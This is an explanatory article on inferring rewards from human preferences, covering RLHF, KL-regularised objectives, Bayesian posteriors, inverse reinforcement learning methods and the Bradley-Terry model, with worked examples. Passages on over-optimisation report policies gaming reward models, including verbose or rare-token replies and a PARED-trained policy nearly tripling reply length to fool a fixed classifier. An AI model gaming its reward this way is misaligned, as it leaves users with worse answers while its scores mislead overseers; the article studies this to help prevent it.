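# Inferring Rewards from Preferences: Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Bayesian Posteriors and RLHF

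## What are reward models, preference data and posteriors?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of language models train reward models on preference data, which are records of which of two responses a person chose. They use this data because nobody has written a formula for a helpful answer. They then train the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

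Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older problem of inferring what someone values from what they do. Bayesian versions return a posterior, which is a probability distribution over all the candidate reward functions, rather than only the function that best explains the person's choices. The posterior shows how strongly those choices support each candidate.

### Policy, reward and the single choice

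In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in some state, receives a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model fits this description if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a small example. The state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", which is added to the text to form the new state, then adds "blue" and stops. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new state, but no outside rule assigns a reward to a sentence about the sky the way the rules of a board game determine a win or a loss. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe text generation as a decision process with the reward function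 missing, and developers have to supply that function from data.

Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue and the model writes a sixty-token reply. Each token could count as a separate decision, but the reward model scores only the finished reply, and no new information arrives while the model is writing. *Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that the problem reduces to one with two states, the prompt and the end state that generation always reaches. The whole reply then counts as a single action. This simpler problem is a contextual bandit, which *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) defines as a problem where an agent observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the choice does not affect the next state. Machine translation researchers had already taken this view before large language models existed, treating a full translated sentence as the action.

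Both descriptions are legitimate, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) presents them as the token-level and completion-level views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the completion-level view gives sparse feedback, with one number for an entire response. That view is still convenient for inferring rewards, since people compare whole replies and seldom single words. It suits tool-using models less well. Lambert observes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, with revisions into 2026) that training for multi-step tool use looks more like classic reinforcement learning, because the model acts and sees results many times before any reward arrives.

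### RLHF in three steps

The standard pipeline dates from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI used the pipeline to turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers from a team of 40 contractors wrote the responses they would want to see, and the model learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer. The last step, reinforcement learning, needed no new human judgements. The language model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal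 policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring text more likely. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with new comparisons of the improved model's outputs.

The reward model is usually a language model. Lambert describes the common design, in which engineers add a small layer to the fine-tuned model from the first step. This layer converts the model's internal representation of the final token into a single score. Training raises the score of the response the annotator chose relative to the one they rejected.

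Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Most of these labellers came from the team that had supplied the training data, which could have weakened the result, but a separate group whose judgements were not used in training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues claimed nothing about human values at large.

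Training has since expanded to include more stages. Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a longer "post-training" process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of post-training. When a task has no automatic check, the reward still has to come from somebody's judgement.

### What a preference record contains

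Sun and van der Schaar write each entry in a preference dataset as a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the response the annotator preferred, and $y^-$ is the other response. Here is an invented entry:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt, $x$ | Why is the sky blue? |
| Preferred response, $y^+$ | Air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches us from every part of the sky. At sunset the light crosses more air, loses its blue and looks red. |
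| Other response, $y^-$ | Because air scatters blue light more than red light. |

Both answers are correct. The label means only that one annotator preferred the first to the second, and in other entries both responses may be poor. The triple also doesn't include a reason, so the annotator may have liked the extra length, the remark about sunsets, or the tone. Even the strength of the preference tends to be lost. Lambert notes that some early projects asked annotators to rate their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the rating to a plain choice before training the reward model. A ranking of four responses can be split into six pairwise comparisons of this kind.

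Developers use preference data, even though each comparison carries little information, because comparisons are easy to collect. Most people find it far easier to say which of two explanations they prefer than to write a good one, and Sun and van der Schaar give this as a main reason why preference data scale better than demonstrations.

### The objective

The third step of RLHF has a compact mathematical statement:

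$$
\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]
$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The symbol $\rho$ stands for the collection of training prompts, $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the prompts and responses drawn. The first term is therefore the average score of the policy's own replies. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from it:

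$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].
$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when the new policy often produces text that the reference policy would rarely produce. If the reference policy gives a reply a probability of one in a thousand and the new policy gives it one in ten, that reply contributes $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ each time the new policy produces it.

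The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. For example, a prompt might have only two possible replies, equally likely under the reference policy, which the reward model scores at 1 and 0. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. It gives the better-scoring reply 73% of the time when $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta=0.25$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only the top-scoring reply, which is safe only if the score is completely reliable.

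### Best-of-n sampling and over-optimisation

A reward model can also improve answers without further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model draws $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user receives the first. Lambert stresses that the method does not change the language model's parameters. It requires extra computation for every answer, but experimenters like it because they can control how strongly the reward model influences the output by changing $n$.

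Optimising a policy too hard against a reward model can make its responses worse. The score is a proxy for quality, and some responses score well only because the reward model overrates them. Searching through more candidates turns up more of these responses as well as more good ones. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the score continues to rise while true quality falls. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident replies that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and strings of rare tokens that score highly only because of accidents in the reward model's training. He distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can score very well on new prompts, but those scores don't reliably measure quality. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy's text similar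 to what it produced before, and experiments that track score and quality together show them diverging as the policy moves away. However, the penalty depends only on the current and original policies, so it is no larger for a reply whose score rests on little evidence than for an equally unusual reply whose score rests on ample evidence.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Telling those two cases apart requires a way to work out what the evidence supports. Bayesian statistics provides one, which a coin example can illustrate. A drawer holds equal numbers of three kinds of coin, which land heads 25%, 50% and 75% of the time. Someone takes one out without knowing its kind. The prior is the probability of each kind before any toss, here one third. Four tosses give three heads and then a tail. The likelihood is the probability of that sequence under each hypothesis, which is about 0.012 for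 the 25% coin, 0.063 for the 50% coin and 0.105 for the 75% coin. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is 6.5%, 34.8% and 58.7% for the three kinds.

After three heads in four tosses, the best guess is the 75% coin, but that guess would be wrong about four times in ten. After thirty heads in forty tosses, the best guess is the same, and the extra evidence shows only in the posterior, which now exceeds 99% for that coin.

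For rewards, a pair of responses takes the place of the coin and an annotator's verdict takes the place of a toss. The hypotheses are reward functions. Each implies a probability that an annotator will choose one response over the other, most often through the Bradley-Terry model, which makes that probability a logistic function of the difference in reward. With $D$ for the preference data, Bayes' rule reads

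$$
p(r\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid r)\,p(r),
$$

where $p(r)$ is the prior over reward functions, $p(D\mid r)$ the likelihood of the recorded choices, and $p(r\mid D)$ the posterior over rewards. Averaging a response's reward over this distribution gives its posterior mean reward. The step up from coins is a large one in practice, since three coins fit in a list and the possible reward functions over all text do not. The verdicts also reach beyond the pair in question: a reward function that favours the fuller answer about the sky will usually have implications for answers about the sea.

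Not knowing which coin came out of the drawer is epistemic uncertainty, and more tosses reduce it. Even someone who knows they hold the 75% coin can't be sure how the next toss will land. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more tosses don't reduce it. With preferences, the epistemic uncertainty is about the reward function, and the aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in people's choices that would remain if the reward were known. An ordinary reward model's output doesn't distinguish the two. If it gives a 50% chance that an annotator will prefer the fuller answer, its training data may include hundreds of similar comparisons on which people split evenly, or it may include nothing like this pair. Paying more annotators to compare the answers would be worthwhile only in the second case.

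### Why fitting comparisons is inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Fitting a reward model starts from observed behaviour (here, an annotator's choices) and looks for a reward that would explain it, which is why Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as a form of IRL. They contrast it with imitation, which includes supervised fine-tuning and copies behaviour directly without needing a reward. Lambert agrees that the high-level problem is the same but adds that the methods and interests differ so much that people often treat the two as separate fields. The connection matters mainly because IRL researchers have long had to deal with a problem that the standard RLHF pipeline ignores, which is that more than one reward can explain the same choices. One reward function might give higher scores to longer replies and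 another to replies that mention a related fact, such as the red of sunsets, and both would predict the choice in the record above. Training returns a single network and gives no sign that another reward would also have fit the data. The two functions may rank replies to most everyday prompts the same way, but they differ on a long reply that contains no further facts, and a policy trained against the first will learn to write such replies.

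## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from behaviour?

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) works out which reward functions fit the behaviour of an agent that never makes a mistake. Many do, even in this seemingly easy case where every action is good evidence of what the agent wants. The reward function that gives zero to everything always fits.

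### Which rewards make behaviour optimal

Their setting has a finite number of states, and the observer knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onwards.

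Suppose the agent takes action $a_1$ in every state. (Relabelling the actions makes any fixed policy fit this description.) Let $R$ and $V$ be the lists of rewards and values for all the states, and let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next, so $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal if no other action would lead to better states on average, which means that $P_{a_1}V$ is at least as large as $P_aV$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

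$$
(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\succeq\;0\quad\text{for every other action }a,
$$

where $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative.

For example, if the occupant of a two-room flat can move to the kitchen or the study at any time but always chooses the kitchen, the condition reduces to $R(\text{kitchen})\ge R(\text{study})$. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the study satisfy it, as do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and −5. Giving both rooms the same reward, whether zero or any other constant, also satisfies it, because every action is then equally good and therefore optimal.

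Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding a preference among the solutions. They looked for the reward under which the observed action beats the next-best action by the widest total margin, with a ceiling $R_{\max}$ on the size of any reward and a penalty $\lambda$ that favours rewards with many zeros:

$$
\max_R\;\sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)V\big]_s-\lambda\sum_s|R(s)|\quad\text{subject to the condition above and }|R(s)|\le R_{\max}.
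$$

In the flat, with a ceiling of 1, this gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the study a reward of −1 whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. Above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards return to zero. The occupant's behaviour shows no dislike of the study, so the −1 comes entirely from the rule for choosing among solutions.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing agents that act with some randomness can determine their reward up to a constant, if the agents are observed in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors. Watching the same behaviour for longer does not help, so an observer of the flat would need to see what the occupant does when the kitchen is locked or a third room opens.

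### Matching the expert's features

For many purposes, an observer needs a policy that performs well but doesn't need to know the true reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to find such a policy in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example was motorway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane changes and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down the weights for these factors.

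They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)$, where a feature might record whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. The observer knows the features but not the weights. Each policy then has a list of feature expectations,

$$
\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],
$$

which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average. The policy's expected reward is simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a learner's feature expectations lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most one,

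$$
|w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)|\;\le\;\|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2\;\le\;\epsilon .
$$

The learner therefore performs almost as well as the expert on the true reward, whatever it is.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then runs ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. The algorithm stops when the widest margin falls to $\epsilon$, at which point some mixture of the collected policies comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They also stated that the final weights need not match the expert's.

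The method depends on the features the designer chooses, and its guarantee weakens in proportion to whatever part of the true reward those features miss. Arora and Doshi (2018) survey later methods that allow nonlinear rewards and incomplete observation. Policies that match the same averages can also behave quite differently. Abbeel and Ng's mixtures pick one policy at random at the start of each trip, so to match a driver who spends half of every trip in the middle lane, a mixture could spend half its trips entirely in that lane and the rest entirely outside it.

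### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a principle for choosing among the ways of matching the expert. A trajectory $\tau$ is a complete course of behaviour, such as one journey, and $\phi(\tau)$ is its total for each feature. They considered the probability distributions over trajectories for which the average $\phi(\tau)$ equals the observed average $\bar\phi$, and chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without support from the data.

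To find this distribution, maximise $-\sum_\tau p(\tau)\log p(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)=\bar\phi$ and $\sum_\tau p(\tau)=1$. Attach a multiplier $w$ to the first constraint and $c$ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each $p(\tau)$ to zero. This gives $-\log p(\tau)-1+w\cdot\phi(\tau)+c=0$, and therefore

$$
p(\tau\mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau')).
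$$

The multipliers are the reward weights, and a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. (This form holds when actions have certain outcomes. Chance events add their own probabilities.) Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and worse ones are less likely but never impossible. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $w\cdot\bar\phi-\log Z(w)$, and its gradient is

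$$
\nabla_w=\bar\phi-\sum_\tau p(\tau\mid w)\,\phi(\tau),
$$

the observed features minus the features that the current weights predict. Learning stops when the two agree, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again.

In an invented example, a cyclist has three routes to work and over ten days takes the 1 km route seven times, the 2 km route twice and the 3 km route once. The only feature of each route is its length.

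| Route | Observed | Predicted, $w=0$ | Predicted, $w=-0.6$ | Predicted, $w=-1.06$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 70% | 33% | 54% | 68% |
| 2 km | 20% | 33% | 30% | 24% |
| 3 km | 10% | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Average length | 1.4 km | 2.0 km | 1.62 km | 1.4 km |

With a weight of zero, the model predicts an average of 2 km, so the gradient is 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6. Changing the weight to −0.6 lowers the prediction to 1.62 km, and with further steps the weight settles at about −1.06 per kilometre. The fitted model reproduces the average length exactly but not the individual route frequencies, because length is the only feature it uses to distinguish the routes.

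If all ten days' choices were optimal, as Ng and Russell's condition requires, the cyclist must value all three routes equally, and the only weight that allows this is zero. We can learn from the seven short rides only if we allow for mistakes. The exponential form also gives every candidate weight a likelihood, as Bayesian IRL requires.

### Goals or irrationality?

The negative weight on distance depends on assuming that the cyclist tends to take the routes they prefer. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer could conclude without such an assumption. They described an agent as a reward function and a planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour, which many different pairs of planner and reward function produce.

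A cyclist who usually takes the shorter road may dislike distance and usually choose well. The same record could come from someone who likes distance and usually chooses badly, or from someone with no preference whose habits happen to favour the short road. Recording more trips on the same roads would not separate these explanations. Closing a road would not distinguish the first two either, because reversing both a preference and the way a person acts on it leaves every prediction unchanged.

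Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out degenerate explanations like these. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and proved that the degenerate explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. They argue that a realistic account, with goals, haste, forgetfulness and temptation, needs a longer program, so a preference for simplicity would tend to reject it. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language built around human psychology might make the realistic account the shorter one, but whoever chose that language would have put the assumptions about people into it.

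The usual reply is to accept the argument and supply the missing assumption. People infer each other's goals all the time because they start with similar ideas about what counts as a mistake. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) accordingly describes IRL as inverting a model of how the expert plans. In the earlier example, it is enough to assume that the cyclist is always more likely to take a better route than a worse one. This rules out both a love of distance and indifference, since an indifferent cyclist would take the three routes equally often. But the assumption has to be roughly true. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every IRL algorithm needs such a model and that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

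Inferring a reward from people's direct comparisons also requires a model of how their answers relate to the reward. An annotator who compares two replies has no planning to do, but can still be careless or misled by a confident tone.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one such model covers many kinds of human feedback. A person picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and better options are more likely:

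$$
P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp(\kappa\,r(c))}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp(\kappa\,r(c'))}.
$$

The coefficient $\kappa$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\kappa$ is zero, the choice is random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the best option. When an option is not itself a course of behaviour, $r(c)$ is the average reward of the behaviour it leads to. For example, someone who switches off a robot has chosen a stationary robot over whatever it was about to do.

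If $C$ contains every possible trajectory, the formula describes a demonstration, and with $\kappa=1$ it is Ziebart and colleagues' model. If $C$ contains only two options, dividing top and bottom by $\exp(\kappa r(c_1))$ gives

$$
P(c_1\text{ over }c_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\kappa\,[r(c_1)-r(c_2)])},
$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted cyclist, offered only the 1 km and 2 km routes, would take the shorter one 74% of the time. That figure follows directly from the three-route model, where the two routes have probabilities of 68% and 24%. Demonstrations and comparisons can therefore contribute to a single likelihood for the same reward function. The data only determine the product of $\kappa$ and the reward, so a strong preference acted on carelessly looks the same as a weak preference acted on with care.

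A written reply counts as a choice from the set of all possible replies, so if the model is right, one demonstration carries far more information than a comparison between two. But the model also treats the writer as able to produce any of those replies. Someone who writes a clumsy explanation of why the sky is blue because they never thought of a better one appears to prefer clumsy explanations. The same person might recognise the better explanation at once if shown both.

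### Learning to outperform the demonstrator

Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learner will do about as well as the expert, but this guarantee is weak if the expert is poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) overcame this limit in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, takes a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It applies the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of demonstrations to train a neural network that scores each observation, so that better demonstrations get higher total scores. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy using these scores as the reward.

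Suppose three attempts at a running game reach 100, 200 and 300 metres. A learner that matches the best attempt stops improving at 300. If it instead uses the ranking to infer a reward that rises with distance, that reward will be higher still at 600. On Atari games and simulated robot tasks, policies that Brown and colleagues trained this way often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. The method tolerated errors in the ranking, and it also worked when attempts were ranked only by the order in which a gradually improving learner produced them.

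Sun and van der Schaar put T-REX in the same family as RLHF, and both can assign the wrong reward to behaviour unlike their training data. No demonstration reaches 600 metres, so the network has to extrapolate the reward there from worse attempts. If the longer demonstrations also happened to collect more coins, the network may have learned to reward coins.

### Rewards from demonstrations for language models

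For a language model, a demonstration is a prompt with one good reply, the same material that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Fitting a reward to it requires a model of how rewards produce replies. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective supplies one:

$$
\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},
$$

which is the maximum-entropy formula with the reference policy's probabilities as a starting point. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, look for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under this policy. For a demonstration $y$, the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

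$$
\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big),
$$

again observed minus expected. Each step raises the reward of the demonstration and lowers the reward of replies that the model writes itself. In effect the demonstration wins a comparison against the model's own attempt, without an annotator having to judge the pair.

If the reward function can take any form, this procedure has the same optimum as supervised fine-tuning, since both maximise the probability of the demonstrations. Any advantage of IRL must come from something else, such as restricting the reward's form or training the policy on its own replies. Experiments therefore need to compare IRL with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations.

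DR-IRL, a method Cheng and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, teaches models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers took 1,000 harmful instructions in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and prompted a language model to write refusals. They trained one reward model per category on these demonstrations. They then trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and scores each relative to the group. DR-IRL multiplies these scores by a weight that varies between prompts, partly according to how far the model's reply is from the demonstration. The table gives results on StrongReject, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and refusal rates on toxic prompts from the WildChat collection.

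| Method | StrongReject, Llama-3.1-8B | StrongReject, Qwen-2-7B | WildChat, Llama-3.1-8B | WildChat, Qwen-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 0.41 | 0.38 | 48% | 47% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.50 | 51% | 58% |
| GRPO, standard reward | 0.81 | 0.52 | 56% | 56% |
| GRPO, IRL rewards | 0.89 | 0.60 | 68% | 72% |
| DR-IRL | 0.94 | 0.88 | 74% | 82% |

Scores on mathematics and other general tests held steady or rose. The results are good, but they are weak evidence about the effect of IRL itself. The standard reward was trained on a general preference collection, while the IRL rewards were trained on the new refusals. The fine-tuned model in the comparison did not learn from those refusals either, so better data could account for the whole gain. On Qwen, most of the StrongReject improvement came from the weighting, which is surprising because the part of the weight that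 varies between prompts can only range from about 0.7 to 1.5 when text similarity lies between 0 and 1. The paper is also inconsistent about whether larger weights mark easier or harder prompts. And since every demonstration is a refusal, refusal rates mostly measure how well the policy learned to imitate the demonstrations.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) compares an inverse reinforcement learning method, PARED, with fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. PARED describes each reply by eight numbers: its length, the proportions of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability that a reply is a demonstration rather than one of the policy's outputs. The reward is the logarithm of this probability. The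 classifier can do no better than chance once all these quantities have the same averages in the policy's replies as in the demonstrations, so PARED extends Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to the averages of squares and products. PARED also retrains the classifier on new replies as the policy changes.

Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which answered each prompt once for adults and once for children. The policy was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, judged each trained policy against the original on 400 new prompts per audience. The percentages below exclude ties.

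| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct use of the two quality scores | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. Here, each pair compared a demonstration with one of the policy's own replies. With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED could not replace fine-tuning, but applying it after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations added almost seven points. Maximising only the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning made the model worse, so the gain depended on learning from the demonstrations how to combine the features. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain because the confidence intervals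 overlap.

The pattern held only partly for another model, Gemma 3-4B. Adding PARED raised its win rate from 50.1% to 61.8%, but using the quality scores directly raised it to 75.9%. The reward was also much less useful for choosing among finished answers. Best-of-16 sampling with a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, beat a random choice only 58.2% of the time, although the classifier was good at distinguishing demonstrations from that model's replies. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the sixteen candidates were too similar for selection to make much difference. They used a single judge, so its style preferences may explain part of the gains, and their intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

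Because the reward has only eight inputs, the researchers could see how a policy exploited it. In one experiment, they trained the classifier once and kept it fixed. It had learned that longer replies were more likely to be demonstrations, and the fine-tuned policy's average reply grew during training from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier almost always scored the policy's replies as more demonstration-like than the real demonstrations, and the win rate was 58.1%, far below that of fine-tuning alone. Retraining the classifier during the run kept replies near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate in the table. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a fixed classifier and 84.6% for a retrained one.

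## How do pairwise choices become a reward, and what do they leave undetermined?

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and people still use it to rank sports teams. Each team has a strength $p$, and team $i$ beats team $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$, so a team of strength 3 beats a team of strength 1 three times in four. Lambert shows how reward models adapt the formula by setting $p=e^{r}$, which lets the score $r$ be any real number and gives the logistic form used for rewards.

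The rewards inferred from pairwise choices depend on why an annotator sometimes chooses the worse reply, which is less obvious than why the weaker team sometimes wins a match.

### From noisy impressions to a probability

Suppose an annotator forms an impression $u_i=r_i+\varepsilon_i$ of each response, where $r_i$ is its true reward and $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, interpret the errors as personal biases. Each annotator's choice is then completely predictable, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. They add that the same formula can describe random variation in the comparison itself.

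The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with $P(\varepsilon\le t)=\exp(-e^{-t})$. To find the chance that $y_1$ wins, take each possible impression $u$ of $y_1$, multiply its probability density by the chance that the impression of $y_2$ falls below $u$, and add up the results:

$$
P(y_1\succ y_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_1)}\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_1)}\big)\,\exp\!\big(-e^{-(u-r_2)}\big)\,du .
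$$

Substituting $t=e^{-u}$ simplifies this to

$$
P(y_1\succ y_2)=e^{r_1}\int_0^\infty e^{-t(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})}\,dt=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .
$$

The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of the same scale has a logistic distribution, according to course notes from EPFL. Annotators therefore prefer the higher-reward response 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

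Errors in human judgement need not follow a Gumbel distribution. Gaussian errors give the older Thurstone model, and Sun and colleagues attribute the popularity of the logistic form to its mathematical convenience and somewhat better fit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a wider family of probabilistic reward models. At moderate gaps, a Gaussian curve with a suitable width nearly matches the logistic one, giving 72% and 88% for gaps of 1 and 2. At a gap of 5, though, the logistic curve predicts that the worse response will win about once in 150 comparisons, and the Gaussian curve about once in 600. The rewards inferred from a rare surprising verdict therefore depend on which model is used.

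### The training loss

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single record, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice:

$$
L(\theta)=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad d=r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-).
$$

Its gradient is

$$
\nabla_\theta L=-\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^+)-\nabla_\theta r_\theta(x,y^-)\big].
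$$

The size of each training step is proportional to $1-\sigma(d)$, the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make.

| Gap $d$ in favour of the chosen response | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Weight $1-\sigma(d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |

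A pair with a gap of 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the weight of a pair that the model scores equally. If the rejected reply is gibberish, the model soon learns to score it far below the chosen one, after which the pair contributes almost nothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this a form of implicit hard-example mining and describes the weight as largest when the two scores are similar, but the first row shows that it is larger when the model scores the rejected reply above the chosen one.

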